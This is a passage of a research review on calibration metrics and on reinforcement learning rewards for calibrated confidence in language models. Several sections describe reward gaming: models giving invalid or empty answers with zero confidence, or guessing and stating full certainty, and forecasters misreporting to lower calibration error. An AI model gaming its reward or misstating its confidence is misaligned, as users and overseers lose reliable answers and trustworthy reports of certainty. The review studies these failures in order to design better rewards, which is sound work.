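With G = 0.04, c = 0.7 and t = 0.6, the limits are 0.01 and about 0.06, and the actual loss of 0.05 lies between them. Grouping loss matters most when c is close to the threshold t, because small differences in true probability can then change the best decision.

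Tests of these formulas covered six pretrained language models, 14 hate-speech datasets and 11 thresholds. The estimated loss from miscalibration explained 88% of the variation in how much isotonic regression improved decisions, while ECE explained very little. The estimated loss from grouping explained about half of the variation in the further gains from methods such as fine-tuning the last layer, and none of the standard metrics explained more than a tenth. More advanced recalibration methods did no better than isotonic regression. Recalibrating each region of similar inputs separately did better than isotonic regression and took much less computation than fine-tuning, but improved decisions less than fine-tuning did.

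Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, prove that ECE doesn't rank models by the quality of their yes-or-no decisions under any weighting of the possible costs. The cost of such decisions is a sum over cases, so the effect of changing one forecast doesn't depend on the other forecasts. The effect on ECE can depend on them. Suppose it rains on Monday but not on Tuesday, and we calculate ECE without bins. Raising Monday's forecast from 0.5 to 0.6 moves it closer to the truth. This lowers ECE from 0.55 to 0.1 if Tuesday's forecast is 0.6, but raises it from 0 to 0.45 if Tuesday's forecast is 0.5.

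### Lowering calibration error by misreporting

A forecaster can exploit this dependence between forecasts. Suppose a forecaster honestly gives a 50% chance of rain on each of 50 days, and by chance it rains on 30 of them. The forecaster then knows that the next ten days will be dry:

| Forecast for the ten dry days | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (honest) | 0.083 | 0.208 |
| 50% (dishonest) | 0 | 0.250 |

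With the dishonest forecasts included, 30 of the 60 days are rainy, so the forecaster looks perfectly calibrated. The Brier score gets worse because it compares each forecast with its own outcome. The incentive to forecast dishonestly comes from measuring calibration on a limited number of outcomes, since the honest forecaster's ECE is due to chance rather than miscalibration.

A calibration measure is truthful if honest forecasts minimise its expected value. In 2024, Nika Haghtalab and colleagues showed that existing measures for sequences of forecasts were far from truthful. They proposed measuring smooth calibration error on a random subset of the forecasts, and proved that the expected error of honest forecasts is then within a constant factor of the lowest possible. In 2025, Jason Hartline, Lunjia Hu and Yifan Wu proposed a measure that is exactly truthful when predictions are evaluated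 as a batch. Truthful measures remove the incentive to lie, but they still measure only calibration, so they don't reveal grouping loss.

### What researchers should report

Chidambaram and Ge recommend reporting a proper loss alongside calibration error and accuracy. They demonstrated why with a Vision Transformer on ImageNet, by replacing its confidence in every answer with its average accuracy on held-out images:

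| Version | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.14% | 9.42% | 0.654 | 0.227 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.14% | 2.59% | 0.568 | 0.220 |
| Same confidence for every answer | 85.14% | 0.18% | 1.447 | 0.275 |

The last version would rank first in a paper that reported only accuracy and ECE. The jump in log loss somewhat exaggerates the harm of the constant confidence, because Chidambaram and Ge also spread the remaining probability evenly over the other 999 classes. This discards the network's estimates of how likely each of those classes was.

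The proper loss has to cover the full vector of probabilities. Suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes always gives a wrong top answer with a confidence of 0.002. A Brier score computed only on its top answers would be 0.000004, which is almost perfect, while the full Brier score would be about 1.

Ferrer and Ramos argue that calibration error should play no part in judging a finished system, because a system with a lower proper loss has better probabilities even if it is worse calibrated. They recommend dividing the loss by that of a constant forecast equal to the overall class frequencies. A result above 1 then means the system does worse than a forecast that ignores the inputs. They consider calibration error useful only during development, to show whether recalibration is worthwhile, and measure it by how much recalibration lowers the loss.

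Proper losses also have limits. Perez-Lebel and colleagues note that a Brier score of 0.15 could come from a model with perfect probabilities on a hard problem or a poor model on an easy one. Schneider and colleagues object that log loss emphasises extreme decision thresholds and the Brier score weights all thresholds equally, so neither reflects that missing a disease is often much worse than treating someone needlessly. They propose proper losses weighted by the harm users expect from each kind of error, which is compatible with Ferrer and Ramos's advice.

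Ferrer and Ramos are right about a system that nobody can change. If users can recalibrate it, the loss after recalibration matters more, because recalibration can reverse the ranking of two models. Reporting the loss before and after recalibration would serve both users who can recalibrate and those who can't.

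## Whether rewarding calibration changes the accuracy of language models

Training for many language models includes reinforcement learning in which a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones. Since 2025, researchers have tried adding a reward for well-calibrated confidence. On the kinds of question used in training, this has usually left accuracy unchanged or lowered it by up to three percentage points, and calibration has improved a lot. On new kinds of question, calibration has usually improved too, but remains much worse than the best results on familiar ones.

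### Three kinds of confidence

A language model assigns probabilities only to the next token, so researchers have to choose what counts as its confidence in a whole answer. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) lists three options: the probability of the answer's tokens, the agreement among several sampled answers, and a number that the model writes when asked how sure it is.

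Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia writes "Canberra" 40% of the time, "It is Canberra" 40% of the time and "Sydney" 20% of the time. The token probability of "Canberra" is 40%, 80% of the model's answers agree on Canberra, and the model might state a confidence of 95%.

Different measures of a model's confidence can behave very differently. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compared token probability and stated confidence for the same answers from one model. Their ECE was almost the same (36% and 37%), but token probability had an AUROC of 72%, while stated confidence, at 50%, was no better than chance at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. Token probability was too high because the model had usually settled on an answer while reasoning and then wrote it out with near certainty.

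*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) measured confidence by how often a model's answers agreed. It found that models fresh from pretraining were well calibrated when they answered immediately, but underconfident on maths problems when they reasoned first. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) found that stated confidence varied even among answers with the same meaning. Its method therefore rewards calibrated agreement instead, which cut average ECE by up to 57% and kept accuracy competitive.

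### Why rewarding only correct answers encourages guessing

In a common training method called GRPO, the model answers each question several times. A right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. Admitting ignorance also gets 0, so a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected reward. The stated confidence doesn't affect the reward, so the model isn't penalised for stating 100% confidence in every guess.

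Early reports of harm to calibration were about a different method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers people prefer. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) cites reports from 2022 and 2023 that this method made models miscalibrated by concentrating their probability on fewer answers.

Training on correctness alone affects calibration differently depending on where researchers measure it. The table shows the ECE of stated confidence before and after such training, with results from Damani and colleagues and from Lee and Lee's *RL-ARC* (October 2026). HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several paragraphs.

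| Source | Model and training data | ECE, familiar tasks | ECE, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 53% → 37% | 40% → 46% |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 39% → 26% | 45% → 49% |
| Damani and colleagues | OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | 79% → 38% | 48% → 48% |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 34% → 36% | 28% → 29% |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 54% → 40% | 49% → 50% |
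| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B, maths | 42% → 32% | 34% → 48% |
| Lee and Lee | Llama-8B, maths | 63% → 35% | 44% → 53% |

ECE fell on familiar tasks in six of the seven rows, largely because the models became more accurate. In the top row, accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 40% to 63%. On new tasks, accuracy changed much less, and ECE rose in six of the seven rows. The trained model in the top row had an ECE equal to its error rate (37% on HotpotQA and 46% on new tasks) because it stated close to 100% confidence in almost every answer.

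Ma and colleagues conclude that this training makes overconfidence worse, but their results are mixed. In Qwen3-8B's answers to maths problems, ECE fell from 31% to 25% by token probability and from 44% to 37% by stated confidence. Their conclusion relies on a measure that counts only the overconfident bins. This measure rose from 31% to 36% for token probability but fell for stated confidence. By the paper's formula, it is one part of ECE and can't exceed it, so the 36% reported alongside an ECE of 25% can't have been calculated with that formula. The training more clearly harmed ranking, as AUROC fell from 80% to 75% for token probability and from 61% to 53% for stated confidence.

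### The RLCR reward

Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards). The model reasons, answers, discusses what could be wrong with its answer, and states a confidence q. Its reward is

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At a confidence of 0.8, a right answer earns 0.96 and a wrong one −0.64.

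If an answer has a chance p of being right, its expected reward is p minus the expected Brier score, which simplifies to

p² − (q − p)²

The expected reward is therefore highest when the model states a confidence of p, the probability that its answer is correct, and that reward is p². Because p² increases with p, the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. An answer with a 70% chance of being correct earns 0.49 on average and one with a 20% chance earns 0.04, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence earns nothing.

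This guarantee applies to answers whose stated confidence matches their chance of being correct. A model that states 100% confidence in an answer with a 40% chance of being correct receives an average reward of −0.2, so it could increase its reward by giving up. Lowering its confidence to 40% would increase the average reward further, to 0.16, but training is not guaranteed to find that solution.

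### Why the choice of penalty matters

Log loss is also a proper score, but subtracting it from the correctness reward gives an honest answer an expected reward of

p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)

This is negative for many answers, as it also is if the Brier penalty counts double:

| Chance of being right | Brier penalty | Double Brier penalty | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
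| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

A deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0 under all three penalties. On average, that is more than an honest answer earns if its chance of being right is below about 65% with the log penalty, or below 50% with the double Brier penalty.

Damani and colleagues prove that no fixed bonus for correct answers solves this problem for log loss, because log loss has no upper limit. The practical remedy in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is to multiply the log penalty by about 0.19 and keep confidence between roughly 0.5% and 99.5%.

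Damani and colleagues tested the two penalties on a toy task. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown lottery with five outcomes and had to predict the next draw, but it could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. With the log penalty, it learned to give the invalid answer nearly every time, so its ECE and accuracy were both zero. With the Brier penalty, its accuracy was 34% and its ECE was 2%. On HotpotQA, the log penalty did not lead the model to do this, and accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the Brier penalty.

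Tan, Lin and colleagues did find this kind of cheating on ordinary questions. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed, and compared its accuracy on questions of different difficulty:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| With Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| With double Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
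| With log penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| With log penalty multiplied by 0.19 | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |

The double Brier and full log penalties caused the largest relative drops in accuracy on hard questions. This fits the theory, because giving up increases the expected reward most when the chance of being right is lowest. On one set of maths problems, the double Brier penalty hardly changed accuracy, but on a harder set, both penalties reduced it to almost zero.

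Rewarding calibration alone is even worse for accuracy, because a model can get the maximum reward by giving an empty answer with zero confidence. Damani and colleagues applied this reward to a model already trained for accuracy, and its accuracy fell to zero.

### RLCR's results

For their main experiments, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, some with one or both of the relevant paragraphs missing, or on 15,000 maths problems. They also trained two other models on HotpotQA. New tasks included trivia, science and common-sense questions. Each cell compares training on correctness alone with RLCR:

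| Model and training data | Accuracy, familiar | ECE, familiar | Accuracy, new | ECE, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 63.0% → 62.1% | 37% → 3% | 53.9% → 56.2% | 46% → 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 72.9% → 72.7% | 26% → 10% | 52.5% → 50.9% | 49% → 25% |
| OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | 61.7% → 61.3% | 38% → 9% | 50.8% → 49.3% | 48% → 20% |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 62.7% → 61.8% | 36% → 23% | 65.5% → 65.6% | 29% → 17% |

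On familiar tasks, RLCR lowered accuracy by less than one point in every row. On new tasks, accuracy rose by 2.3 points in one row, fell by about 1.5 in two and hardly changed in the other.

Much of the improvement in calibration was possible without changing the model's answers. Damani and colleagues also trained separate classifiers to predict whether the answers of the correctness-only Qwen2.5-7B were right. This cut ECE to 7% on HotpotQA and 10% on maths. On new tasks, the best classifier reached 24% after HotpotQA training and 27% after maths training, slightly worse than RLCR. RLCR also has the advantage of needing only one model, and after HotpotQA training it ranked answers to new questions better than any classifier did.

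Showing the model examples of careful self-criticism before reinforcement learning improved calibration further, but accuracy on new tasks fell to 43.8%. The model often reached the right answer in its reasoning but then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. It had apparently learned to do this from the maths problems. Adding one sentence of instructions raised accuracy to 49.8%.

Stated confidence can also raise accuracy after training. Damani and colleagues had the RLCR model answer each question several times and weighted each answer's vote by its stated confidence, which beat an ordinary majority vote on average across seven datasets. This method relies on the model being more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, which good calibration alone does not guarantee.

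### Other groups found larger losses of accuracy

Lee and Lee compared RLCR with their own method, RL-ARC, in which the model states one confidence in its reasoning, r, and another in its answer, a. Their reward is the RLCR reward minus an extra penalty:

λ₁(a − r)² if the answer is right, and λ₂r² if it is wrong

The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of each part. The aim is to stop the model from being confident in an answer that rests on reasoning it doubts. These are results after training on maths, with each cell giving correctness-only training, RLCR and RL-ARC in that order:

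| Model | Accuracy, familiar | ECE, familiar | Accuracy, new | ECE, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9 / 54.8 / 56.5% | 40 / 22 / 18% | 47.6 / 46.0 / 47.3% | 50 / 20 / 16% |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.6 / 66.0 / 66.1% | 32 / 16 / 15% | 47.2 / 51.0 / 51.6% | 48 / 22 / 17% |
| Llama-8B | 59.5 / 52.1 / 56.7% | 35 / 29 / 25% | 40.5 / 42.1 / 43.3% | 53 / 28 / 19% |

RL-ARC was more accurate and better calibrated than RLCR in every comparison, but on familiar tasks it was still slightly less accurate than training on correctness alone. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on new tasks was higher with the calibration rewards, mainly because they prevented a loss. The model scored 51.4% on those tasks before any of this training, and the rewards added almost nothing to that score.

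RL-ARC's reward is also no longer proper when both extra penalties apply. If λ₁ and λ₂ are both 1 and an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the model maximises its expected reward by stating about 58% confidence. This pull towards lower confidence would help on new tasks, where these models are overconfident. But it can't fully explain RL-ARC's ECE on those tasks, because the penalty on wrong answers alone gave a similar ECE (15%). Under that penalty, the model still maximises its expected reward by stating the true chance that its answer is right.

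Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, provide some of the strongest evidence that RLCR lowers accuracy, because they averaged results over three training runs of Qwen3-8B. RLCR models scored 68.2% on maths and 55.3% on programming, compared with 70.6% and 58.1% for models rewarded for correctness alone. Models trained on maths did about equally well on programming with either reward (50.2% and 49.5%), but models trained on programming did worse on maths with RLCR (51.5% against 56.4%).

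*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) found that rewarding calibration did not consistently raise or lower accuracy. Qwen3-8B trained with RLCR was more accurate on medical diagnoses (55% against 50%) but slightly less accurate on programming and on HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs.

### Whether the two goals conflict

Ma and colleagues argue that the loss of accuracy is inherent in rewards that combine accuracy and calibration. When a model is overconfident on a question and its right answers tend to have higher confidence than its wrong ones, making the right answers more likely raises average confidence, but better calibration requires lowering it. They prove that, in this case, training for the two goals moves the model's parameters in opposing directions.

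Their calculation of the direction that improves calibration treats accuracy as fixed. But raising accuracy also narrows the gap between accuracy and confidence. Suppose right answers have a confidence of 0.95 and wrong ones 0.85. Moving ten percentage points of probability from wrong answers to right ones raises accuracy by ten points and average confidence by only one, so calibration improves. The conflict disappears if the calculation includes this effect and measures miscalibration as the squared gap between average confidence and accuracy.

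A combined reward can still be harder to learn from, and Ma and colleagues' experiments support their remedy, DCPO, better than their proof does. DCPO applies the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer tokens, and the calibration reward only to the stated confidence. On five sets of maths problems, it reached 60.8% accuracy with an ECE of 13%. When they combined the two rewards again, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 26%. RLCR's most striking accuracy loss in their tests, from 40.0% to 32.8% on the AIME24 mathematics competition, is weaker evidence because the competition has only 30 problems.

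In Fan and colleagues' three runs, DCPO was again about as accurate as training on correctness alone. It improved ranking, but its ECE on maths was no better (22% against 20%).

Fan and colleagues' own method, CREDO, uses the model's confidence to guide training. It reserves two tokens for "high" and "low" confidence and measures confidence by their relative probability, which training can adjust directly. It gives more weight to answers whose correctness doesn't match the model's confidence, such as a wrong answer given with 90% confidence. CREDO was more accurate than correctness-only training on both maths and programming. Removing the extra weighting lowered accuracy on both, though that test used only one training run. This is the best evidence here that confidence training can raise accuracy, but the gain came from using confidence to weight answers during training.

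### How far calibration carries over to new tasks

RLCR had a lower ECE on new tasks than correctness-only training in every comparison by Damani and colleagues, Lee and Lee, and Fan and colleagues, often by about half. RLCR's ECE still ranged from 17% to 28%, so a user could not treat the stated confidence as the probability that an answer was correct. Image classifiers also tend to become less calibrated when the data change.

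Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, found a case from March 2026 in which calibration did not carry over at all. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to judge answers it had already written, so training could not change its accuracy. One version used a Brier reward. Another learned to match an estimate of uncertainty based on how much the meanings of several sampled answers varied, which Jenane and colleagues had first recalibrated using labelled answers. They trained both on trivia and general-knowledge questions, then tested them on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems:

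| Version | ECE, familiar questions | AUROC, familiar questions | ECE, GSM8K | AUROC, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 42.0% | 51.9% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| Untrained, reasoning first | 34.2% | 66.2% | 22.3% | 62.2% |
| Brier reward | 15.7% | 83.4% | 33.3% | 66.9% |
| Entropy-based reward | 7.2% | 81.5% | 3.2% | 66.7% |

The Brier reward cut ECE from 42% to 16% on familiar questions but left it at about 33% on GSM8K. The trained versions reason before stating their uncertainty, so the fairer comparison is with the untrained model that also reasoned first. Compared with that model, the Brier reward made calibration on GSM8K worse. The ranking of answers by confidence still improved, so the model had learned something general about which answers were doubtful, but not how to express that doubt as an accurate number. Recalibration on labelled GSM8K answers could correct the numbers.

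The entropy-based reward did much better on GSM8K, but one new dataset is little evidence that it would do so elsewhere. The confidences a model states before reinforcement learning may also matter. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that when these are nearly all the same, a calibration reward has little variation to reinforce. Training models to use a wider range of confidences beforehand improved calibration with five reward methods on 16 benchmarks of maths and general reasoning, without reducing accuracy.
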